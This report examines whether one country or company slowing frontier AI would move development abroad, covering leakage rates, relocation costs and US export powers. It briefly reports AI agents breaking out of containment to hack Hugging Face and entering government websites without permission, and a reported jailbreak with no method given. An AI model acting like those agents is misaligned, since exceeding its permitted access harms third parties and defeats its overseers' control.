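# Whether advanced AI development will stay in a few countries, and what that means for arguments against slowing down alone

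## What frontier AI development needs, and what restraint by one country would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, and a frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near that level. "General-purpose" means one model can write software, answer medical questions and operate other programs, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. The best-known frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all American. Several Chinese companies are behind them, and developers in other countries are much further back.

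The usual objection to restricting frontier AI development in one country is that developers will move abroad or that rivals will build the technology anyway. These two claims need different evidence. The first, relocation, means that a developer moves its work to another country to escape the rules. The second, substitution, means that a rival does more because another developer does less, even if nobody moves. Both claims depend on what the work requires and who would remain free to do it.

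### Compute, people, money and data

Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text or program, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) after each error. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers also run many smaller experiments to help them design the large training runs.

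Frontier AI development needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. In *Geopolitics of AI*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google and Meta train their own frontier models, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from cloud companies. A developer can use the same chips for research or for serving customers, so it can cut back its research without closing its products.

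Compute on this scale takes a great deal of capital. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay such prices expect growth, which makes it harder for a company to slow down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), writes that the likely market reaction gives even companies that sincerely want to slow down a strong incentive not to.

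Skilled staff are harder to count. The people who know how to run the largest training jobs work mostly for a handful of companies, and those companies' models now do part of the work. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude accounted for more than 80% of contributions to the company's codebase by mid-2026, and that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as two years earlier. In an internal survey of 130 employees, the median respondent estimated that AI help had increased their output fourfold. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, and people are not very good at estimating their own productivity. Still, if even part of the gain is real, models running on compute now do some of the research work, and a developer that loses access to its chips or its best model also loses some of its capacity to do research.

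The last input is data: text, code and images from the internet, material that developers license or commission, and large collections of tasks for reinforcement learning. Data crosses borders more easily than chips or people do. Some of it comes from the leading models themselves. Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called distillation, lets a follower copy some of the leader's ability without repeating all of its work.

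AI capability also spreads when developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model once copies exist, whereas a developer can withdraw a closed model at any time because customers reach it only through the company's own servers.

Governments have tried hardest to control the flow of chips. The United States tries to keep advanced AI chips from China through export controls, which are laws that ban or require a license for the sale or transfer of listed goods and technology to other countries. These controls work imperfectly because chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The exact amount is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even the low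 end would still be a lot of smuggling.

### Forms of unilateral restraint

Unilateral restraint means that one company or country slows, limits or stops AI development without a promise that others will do the same. Such measures vary widely in strength, and much of the disagreement about whether restraint "hands the lead" to someone else arises because people have different measures in mind.

A company can pause training, as OpenAI did after a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. The company also had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its own safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week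 stop to reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, so much of the company's research went on during the pause.

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again in late September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by entering government websites without permission. The company said it would restart only once it was confident that it had added enough safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It did not make either restart depend on what its rivals did. A conditional pause, by contrast, ends if others do not join within a stated time or on stated terms.

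A company can also finish a model and withhold it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was not satisfied with how it balanced that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Beaumont that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". A developer that withholds a model loses sales and keeps the model away from outside users. This need not slow research much, since the developer can keep using the model internally unless it rules that out too.

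Pacing means deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use existing models. It is milder than a full pause and may last much longer. The word comes from the campaign of 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took it up that September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He explained that under pacing, training and technical progress continue, but companies get enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

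In December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models before release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), the reasoning was that frontier development sits mainly in the United States and China, so a British rule could restrict British access to overseas technology. The fear is that foreign developers would keep their products out of Britain, rather than that developers would relocate, since Britain has comparatively little frontier development to lose.

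Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that US Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Existing laws are lighter and come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, an approach described in GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Disclosure laws of this kind may embarrass a careless developer, but they do not by themselves delay a release.

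The strictest of these measures is a cap on research compute. No country has one. The nearest example is a California bill, SB 27, which the state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a close reading of the text by a writer who follows AI policy, lists its main provisions:

- proportional limits on the compute that goes into AI research and development
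- minimum spending on safety and security
- a delay before a developer may use a new model for AI research
- possible limits on the speed of capability gains, and even on their absolute level, which the government could move over time

Mowshowitz supports the bill, expects "some very good objections" to its key provisions, and has no doubt that it could seriously slow progress. The bill is a state bill, but most leading American developers have their headquarters in California, so for the relocation argument it is close to a national rule.

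A release test that takes three months delays a developer's sales of a model, but the developer can spend those months training the next one. A research cap stops or slows that training, so any rival outside the cap gains on the developer for as long as the cap lasts.

### Who the parties are and what each can do

If one company pauses AI development on its own, every rival at home and abroad can continue. If a government limits all the developers on its territory, only rivals abroad can continue. A common rule would bind every developer in the race, but no single government can impose one.

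The developer has the most options. Even without a law, it can restrain itself and make that restraint easier to check. Anthropic, for example, has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Faced with a law, a developer can comply, lobby for changes, keep a product out of that market, or try to relocate. It can also ask for rules that would bind its competitors. OpenAI promised in September to advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A developer cannot safely agree in private with its competitors to go slower, because competition law treats many such agreements as collusion. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver for this reason.

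The home government can bind every developer within its reach, which no company can do, but it can also choose not to. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and industry heads agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including independent oversight by their boards and outside evaluators, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Basu describes it as formalised self-regulation. Congress was no more active, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. A government can also tighten export controls to hold a foreign rival back while its own developers slow down, or it can negotiate. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China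 for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed.

Rivals at home matter most when a company acts alone. Martin describes the position of Anthropic and OpenAI as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off if both held back, but neither wants to do so without assurance that the other will too. Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026 to explain why it was not pausing by itself. It said that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field and do little else, and that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify one another. This argument serves the interests of a company that would rather keep going, but it may still be correct. Rivals sometimes match each other's commitments. On the day Amodei made his September commitments, Sam Altman,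 the head of OpenAI, promised that his company would match them.

A national law cannot directly reach rivals abroad. They can continue at the same speed, or speed up because they see an opening. They can also copy what the leader has already done, through distillation or from open-weight models. Or they can slow down, because their own government tells them to or because the same incidents worry them. For an American law, the rivals are Chinese, and an agreement with Beijing looked unlikely in the autumn of 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, reported that experts expected no such deal from the September summit.

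### Why the question became urgent in autumn 2026

The objection is to a proposal that, for years, hardly anyone running a frontier developer was making. That changed in September 2026, when Amodei called for slower development, citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also stressed staying ahead, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*. They argued that slowing down would benefit China, which could be true even if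 no American developer moved abroad.

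## How the argument that restraint moves AI abroad works

The warning that a slowdown would help China is one of three objections that people often treat as one. The displacement objection is that restraint at home causes more development abroad. The futility objection is that restraint changes nothing because others will build the technology anyway. The relative loss objection is that restraint weakens the country's position against its rivals. The three depend on different facts, and displacement and futility partly contradict each other.

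### What each objection needs

A rule displaces AI work only if it causes more of that work to happen abroad. A domestic developer may relocate, or a foreign developer may expand by taking on the customers, staff or chips that the domestic developer gives up. If a Chinese company would train the same models on the same schedule with or without an American rule, the rule has not displaced any work to that company.

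Relocation also requires a country with lighter rules and enough compute, and moving must cost the developer less than complying. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold write in *AI regulation* that a regulated technology company can comply, withdraw from the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity abroad while still hoping to sell to customers at home. Google did something similar with Google Books. It scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence in copyright law, and Europeans could still use the service.

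Companies with purely digital products can evade regulation more easily than those that depend on large physical assets. Frontier AI developers fall in between, because they can send a model abroad as a file but can't move a data centre that way. Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion relatively rare even among digital companies, partly because governments can extend their rules to conduct abroad. The United States did so in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a court had ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. A government could likewise apply its AI law to every model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it. A developer would then gain little by moving unless it also gave up its customers at home. Companies sometimes threaten to leave, but they can easily make such threats without acting on them.

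Restraint at home is futile only if a rival would reach the same capability without the home developer's help, and soon enough to make the delay worthless. People who argue that restraint is futile usually leave out the timing. If the rival would get there a month after the home developer would have, restraint achieves almost nothing, whereas a gap of five years would leave a lot of time for safety work.

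The argument from relative loss assumes the least about other countries, because a rival only has to continue at its present speed. It does require judging how much a lead is worth and how much of it the rule would use up. Washington would also lose less if displaced work went to Britain than if it went to China. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes think that Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse both aim to keep China behind. *Global Times* is a state newspaper with an interest in saying so, but Amodei and the officials who rejected his proposal both treat the American lead as something to protect.

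All three objections concern unilateral restraint, and they are much weaker against a common rule. *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mocks an opponent who answers every proposal for a mutual pause by saying that China would race ahead during a unilateral one. The supporter concedes that China might refuse to join, or might join and cheat. Those are better objections to a mutual pause, but they need separate evidence.

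### The leakage rate

Climate economists have studied displacement for decades, and their measure of it also applies to AI. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. For AI, let R be the development that a rule prevents at home and A the extra development it causes abroad. The leakage rate is A/R, and the net reduction in development worldwide is R − A, or R(1 − A/R).

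Suppose a rule prevents research at home that would have used 100,000 H100-equivalents for a year, and as a result foreign developers use 30,000 more than they otherwise would have. The leakage rate is 30%, and frontier research worldwide uses 70,000 fewer H100-equivalents that year.

The foreign developers had already planned to use another 200,000 H100-equivalents. These are not part of A, because the rule did not cause their use. CEESE's *Carbon leakage* quotes an International Energy Agency definition that likewise counts only increases that result from the policy. An observer who counted all the foreign work done after the rule would report leakage of 230%, when the real figure was 30%.

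The displacement and futility arguments conflict, because the more of the foreign work would have happened anyway, the less of it the rule can have caused. If China is already building as fast as its chips allow, an American rule would cause little leakage to China unless the rule also freed up chips for China.

The rate would exceed 100% if an American pause persuaded another government to start a crash programme larger than the work the pause had stopped, because the world would end up with more development than before. If rivals slowed down in response instead, the rate would be negative, with A below zero and a net reduction larger than R.

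### A measured case from oil

No country has capped frontier AI research, so AI leakage cannot be measured yet. Oil is a useful comparison because a tax on extraction, like a cap on AI research, restricts producers in one place while producers elsewhere can still expand. Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying supply-side climate policies*, estimated the leakage from such taxes in two stages.

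The study began with 84 changes to oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019, 54 increases and 30 cuts. For each change, it compared a company's activity in the country that changed its tax with the same company's activity elsewhere over the same years, which removes influences that affect the whole company, such as the world oil price. A tax increase of one percentage point cut spending on exploration by 2.6% on average and discoveries by about 4.3%. Output from existing conventional fields did not change noticeably.

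The economists also tested whether companies moved their exploration to escape taxes. If they had, a company that faced higher taxes in other countries should have explored more in this one. The economists found no sign of that, though the result is less certain for small companies, where the data were thin.

The second stage was a field-by-field simulation of the world oil market from 2020 to 2100. In one scenario, only the countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, raise their production taxes by 20 percentage points. Their oil then produces about 203 billion tonnes less carbon dioxide over the period, which is R. Worldwide emissions fall by only 54 to 107 billion tonnes because producers elsewhere extract more, so the leakage rate is 47–73%. The rate is 16–37% in the first five years and reaches 58–82% by 2100.

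Almost all of this happens through the oil price. When the OECD countries produce less, the price rises and producers elsewhere drill more. For a small cut in supply, the leakage rate is s/(s + d), where, for each dollar the price rises, s is the number of extra barrels foreign producers supply and d is the number of barrels buyers stop buying. If s is 2 and d is 1, foreign producers replace two-thirds of the cut. The ranges in the study come from different assumptions about how strongly buyers respond to the price.

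Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024) took estimates of how producers and buyers respond from earlier research and ran the calculation many times with different values. They also accounted for differences in emissions between oils, since a replacement barrel can do more or less harm than the one it replaces. Similarly, the AI developer that takes over the work may be more or less careful than the one that stopped.

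The oil percentages do not carry over to AI, which has no single world price. If an American developer cut back, leakage would occur as customers and investors went to foreign developers instead, and as those developers obtained any chips that became available, although American export controls partly keep chips from China. Still, the oil case shows that leakage can be large even if no company moves. Leakage also grows with time because producers elsewhere need years to expand, which suggests that a short pause would leak less than a long one. A policy with heavy leakage can still achieve a good deal. The OECD tax achieved about two-thirds of the reduction that a worldwide tax would have.

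### Who gets there first

Many people who want a slowdown care less about the total amount of AI research than about when somebody first builds a dangerous capability. The numbers in the following example are invented.

The leading home developer would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, and a foreign rival would reach it in 32. The home government then forbids the work indefinitely. The developer can stop or move abroad. Moving delays it by 12 months, because it has to find chips, electricity and staff there, so it reaches the capability in 36 months.

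The rival arrives first, at 32 months, whether the developer obeys the rule or leaves. Because a rival will build the technology anyway, leaving does not change the first arrival date, which makes the threat to leave much weaker. The same assumption limits what the rule can achieve. However strict the rule is, it delays the first arrival by only 8 months.

The answer changes with the assumptions:

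| Case | Rival arrives (month) | Developer arrives if it moves (month) | Delay if it obeys (months) | Delay if it moves (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 32 | 36 | 8 | 8 |
| The rival speeds up | 27 | 36 | 3 | 3 |
| The rival depends on the leader's results | 44 | 36 | 20 | 12 |
| Moving costs only 3 months | 32 | 27 | 8 | 3 |

If the rival responds to the rule by speeding up, the delay shrinks whether or not the developer moves. If the rival reached the dangerous capability in 22 months, the rule would be a mistake, because the capability would appear two months earlier than it would have without the rule.

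A rival may also get much of its speed from reading the leader's research and distilling its models. Without a leader to follow, it might need 44 months. Restraint then delays advanced AI by 20 months if the developer obeys but only 12 if it moves, so its departure does real harm. Measured lags between leaders and followers do not show whether a rival depends this much on the leader, because they already include whatever help the follower gets. Moving is also harmful when it slows the developer only slightly. A developer that loses only 3 months by moving arrives at 27 months, ahead of the rival, and most of the delay disappears.

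All four cases follow one rule. Let L be the number of months by which the rival trails the leader's original date once the restraint is in force, and C the number of months by which moving delays the developer. If the developer obeys, the delay is L. If it moves, the delay is L or C, whichever is smaller. Moving therefore does harm only when C is less than L, by shortening the delay by L − C months.

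The threat to relocate and the claim that rivals will build advanced AI anyway weaken each other. If a rival is only slightly behind, restraint gains little, but relocation hardly matters. If the rival is far behind, restraint gains a lot, and relocation could undo much of that gain. Either situation is possible, but an opponent of restraint who warns about both relocation and rivals should explain how far behind the rival is.

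Whether a developer leaves also depends on its own interest. Under a milder rule that delayed it by 4 months, it would arrive at 28 months if it obeyed and 36 if it left. It would have no reason to leave for speed, though it might still go to avoid a tax or legal liability. The risk of relocation is therefore mainly an argument against long pauses and hard caps on research, and a weak one against the disclosure laws that American states have passed so far.

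### Competitors at home

A developer's threat to leave is also weaker if it has rivals in the same country. Suppose the leader leaves, but a second developer, subject to the same rule, stays. If the second developer was 3 months behind, the country has lost only a 3-month lead, and it keeps the data centres. If OpenAI or Anthropic left, its cloud provider could rent the same chips to a competitor, and employees who did not want to emigrate could look for work at that competitor. The country would lose something, but much less than if it had only one frontier developer.

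This reasoning fails if every developer leaves, and a strict rule gives them all a similar reason to leave. But they would compete for the same scarce chips and electricity abroad, which would slow each developer's move.

If the leader paused alone, the second developer would reach the dangerous capability at 27 months. The pause would delay the capability by at most 3 months, compared with 8 months under a national rule.

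### The worries that remain

Even when the move leaves the first arrival date unchanged in the simple example, it can do harm in other ways. The developer might settle in the rival's country, or its engineers might take their knowledge to jobs with the rival. If their help brought the rival's arrival forward from 32 months to 28, half of the 8-month delay would be gone. The move also adds competitive pressure, because a rival that expects the relocated developer to be only 4 months behind has more reason to skip a safety test than one whose closest competitor has stopped.

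Some developers are also more careful than others. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a halt by a single company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the home developer would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the rival a 15% chance. Letting the rival arrive first adds 5 percentage points of risk, so the 8 months have to bring benefits that at least offset that increase. For instance, researchers might use the time to find better safety methods that the rival then adopts.

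Nobody knows these probabilities, and the people most confident that the home developer is the careful one often work for it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a related objection in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He thinks the plan of having careful companies build powerful AI first is much the same as open nationalism about AI, because each side believes it is the good one and speeds up to stay ahead of the bad one. This is a strong reason to be suspicious of claims that the home developer is more careful, though it does not show that all developers are equally careful.

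### "If I don't, someone else will"

In the moral version of the futility objection, a person or company admits that the work is harmful but says that refusing to do it would make no difference. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this argument in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Polish translation, Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he turns it down.

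Glover sees that this defence would excuse nearly anything, since someone can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer. He also thinks that anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute. Asking "what if everyone did that?" does not help much. A full description of the scientist's choice has to mention that an equally qualified replacement is waiting, and the question then usually leads to the same answer as judging the choice by its consequences. Leaving out what others will do can lead to terrible decisions. In Glover's example, a state disarms on the grounds that everyone ought to, and is destroyed because no other state did the same.

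Glover's main reply is that the scientist has counted too few consequences. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for more useful work that the other applicants might not have done. If he refuses on principle, he may also slightly change what his colleagues regard as acceptable, and he can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and plans to work slowly, he has to keep deceiving people, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Small effects can also build on themselves, which Glover calls a spiral. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it falls, and more people sell.

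Glover admits that this reply sometimes fails. A little-known scientist with a large family and no other job offer might do more good overall by taking the job. Some people would still refuse because, even if evil comes into the world, they don't want it to come through them. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle and connects it to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who argued that a person's integrity matters morally in itself. Glover is unconvinced, because he thinks that keeping one's own hands clean can leave other people worse off. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his view as being that an action is not wrong if it really makes no difference.

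A frontier developer seldom meets that condition. In the arrival example, stopping delays the dangerous capability by 8 months, which is a small difference, and Glover treats small differences separately from no difference. He imagines 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 plates and concludes that he has harmed nobody noticeably. The villagers are just as hungry. Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm. A developer that brings a dangerous technology slightly closer is likewise responsible for its share, even if many others are doing the same.

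A dispute in the autumn of 2026 covered many of the same arguments. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had criticised the advice that people at AI companies should "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", meaning they should quit and then warn the public and governments. Alexander would prefer a pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies, but does not think those companies should stop alone. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander compares stopping alone to Ukraine surrendering, or to one country giving up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

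Pace answers with cases in which joining the race is itself wrong. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the militia or arrest it too. Whether this comparison or the one with nuclear weapons fits AI better depends largely on whether careful developers could control what they build. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades as a deterrent without using them, but an AI system that its developer cannot control is dangerous even if the developer means well. The more likely developers are to build such a system, the better Pace's comparison fits.

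Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, puts the burden of proof on those who keep building something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz also thinks that people who leave major AI companies and raise the alarm do have an effect, which is a current example of Glover's point about influence.

A developer can pause without knowing whether others will follow. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a conditional pause during which the company moves staff to safety research and products. In the example above, a leader that paused for 2 months and then resumed development would arrive at 26 months, still 6 months ahead of the foreign rival. Irving acknowledges that the harder part is judging from ambiguous evidence whether the pause has caused others to stop, and that companies do not usually act on such evidence.

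## Whether a frontier developer could leave the country that regulates it

### Threats to leave, and what followed

In May 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Sam Altman warned that OpenAI might "cease operating" there if it could not comply. The draft would have classed ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk, which meant extra obligations before sale. A day later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. The Next Web's *Tech lords threatening to pull services should stop crying wolf* (2023), an opinion article from the same week, listed similar threats. Google had threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, WhatsApp to block its service in Britain, and Meta to shut down Facebook and Instagram in Europe. None had followed through. But companies sometimes carry out narrower threats. Later in 2023, Meta removed news from its platforms in Canada rather than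 pay publishers under a new law.

All of these companies were threatening to withdraw a product, not to relocate. OpenAI did its research in San Francisco and would have continued to do so if it had stopped selling in Europe.

The 2024 dispute over California's SB 1047 dealt more directly with relocation. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener replied that it covered any company doing business in California, so moving away would not avoid it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California while state officials were examining the company's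 restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

Moving from California to Texas is much easier than moving abroad. The company needs no export licence, keeps its American banks and investors, and can keep using the same data centres, many of which are already in other states. A strict California law might bind nearly as many developers as a federal law, but they could escape it more easily if it applied only to work done in the state.

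### Two powers to block a move

An AI company that wanted to get out of the US government's reach entirely would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. In *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the president could stop this with two existing powers, without any action from Congress.

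The Commerce Department uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to license exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, including advanced AI chips. Taking a controlled item out of the country is an export even if the owner does not sell it, so a license requirement can stop a company from shipping its chips to its own building abroad. The government can change which items and destinations need a license. It does not currently require one for most shipments to Europe, so it would have to add that requirement to stop a developer from moving its chips there.

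The United States can quickly extend its chip export controls to more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also lets the commerce secretary add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

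The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers money as well as goods. If the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the government can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. A company moving abroad would have to make many such transactions, including leases, bank transfers and payments to foreign suppliers. Redwood expects the government could describe the loss of control over frontier AI as such a threat. Courts have ruled against the tariffs President Trump imposed under the act, but Redwood thinks those rulings matter little here because they concerned a tax rather than an outright restriction on transactions.

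Breaking either set of rules can lead to prison. Using these rules is also easier than nationalising a company, since a president generally needs Congress's consent to seize private property.

### What a developer would lose at each step

The chips would be the hardest to move. Smugglers often carry a few thousand at a time, but Redwood estimates that a frontier developer would need to move millions. The developer's chips sit in a few large buildings, which makes them easy to watch. If the developer left them behind and bought new ones abroad, the US government could press the manufacturers, which depend on American equipment and software, to refuse the order.

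OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute, so if they left the United States, they would have to give up their data-centre contracts or rely on the US government to let those contracts continue. Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* examined this problem for Anthropic in March 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just announced that he would declare the company a supply chain risk, which would bar it from work for the Pentagon and for other defence contractors. Some Europeans responded by suggesting that Anthropic move to Europe.

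Leicht's answer was that Europe had nowhere near enough compute:

| | Chips or power | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's capacity at Amazon's Rainier project | About 1 million Trainium2 chips, 2.2 gigawatts | Coming online |
| All public AI compute under EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme | About 57,000 chips | Existing |
| FluidStack's planned supercomputer in France | 1 gigawatt | Preliminary agreement |
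| The EU's planned AI Gigafactories | Not yet settled | Operating in 2028 at the earliest |

Anthropic's share of one American project had about 18 times as many chips as Europe's whole public programme, and the company had further capacity at Google and a separate data-centre deal worth $50 billion. The comparison is rough because chips differ in speed and the European figure leaves out private data centres, many of which American cloud companies own. But a developer moving to Europe would need a great deal of capacity at once, and private data centres already have customers. If Anthropic had waited for the Gigafactories, it would have lost nearly two years, compared with the 12 months the developer lost by moving in the earlier arrival example.

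Staff are easier to move, since the US government cannot easily stop people from changing jobs or emigrating. But hundreds or thousands of employees would have to agree to go, and the company could not keep such a large plan secret. Export law can also cover technical information, so the government might restrict what the emigrants could share with their new colleagues. Redwood doubts that the employees' knowledge alone would be enough to compete with the developers that remained.

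A company could move a model's weights (its trained parameters) abroad far more easily than a data centre, because they are a file it can copy. Redwood argues that the government could make taking the weights abroad illegal and arrest the executives responsible, and that it would probably notice, since a highly capable model that appeared abroad without a large training run would look suspicious. The company would have to repeat much of its past work if it left without the weights. If it took them, it could serve its current model once it found enough chips, but it would still need a lot more compute to train the next one.

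A developer that left the United States could have trouble with banking within weeks. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the US government could freeze the company's money in the United States and forbid American banks to deal with it. Nearly every large foreign bank also does business in the United States, so it would be reluctant to take the company as a customer. The company might then struggle to pay its staff.

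A developer that left would also lose investors. Leicht points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public and wanted to do so before OpenAI. Moving would have forced it to persuade investors again, probably on a smaller stock exchange and after OpenAI had listed. The US government could also bar Americans from investing, as it has done with some investment in foreign chip-making.

Redwood thinks a developer that accepted all these losses and left anyway would lose its competitive position unless it had been extremely far ahead. A developer's threat to leave the United States is therefore not very credible, at least if it wants to remain a frontier developer.

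### Whether Washington would use these powers

The US government might not use its power to block a move. Trump has opposed strict AI regulation and might sympathise with a company trying to escape a law passed by Congress. His administration has also been fairly lenient about chip exports. Redwood replies that chip exports leave profits and jobs in the United States, while the departure of a frontier developer would take them away. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and keeping the industry at home has support in both parties.

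Politicians who say regulation would make America lose its lead therefore have a strong reason to stop a developer from taking part of that lead abroad. They could oppose a regulation and still block companies from leaving to avoid it.

Redwood expects much the same if the destination is an ally. The United States has pressed friendly governments before, over bank secrecy, chip exports to China and sanctions on Iran. It could punish a company's leaders and cut the company off from American services without sanctioning the country that took it in. No frontier developer has tried to leave, and this political forecast is less certain than the claim about legal powers.

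### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government used export law against a frontier developer in a 2026 dispute about access to its models. On June 12, it ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

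The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) set out both sides. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI chief, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak serious enough to help produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported a similar account from a senior official.

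Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

On June 26 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the order's restriction on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

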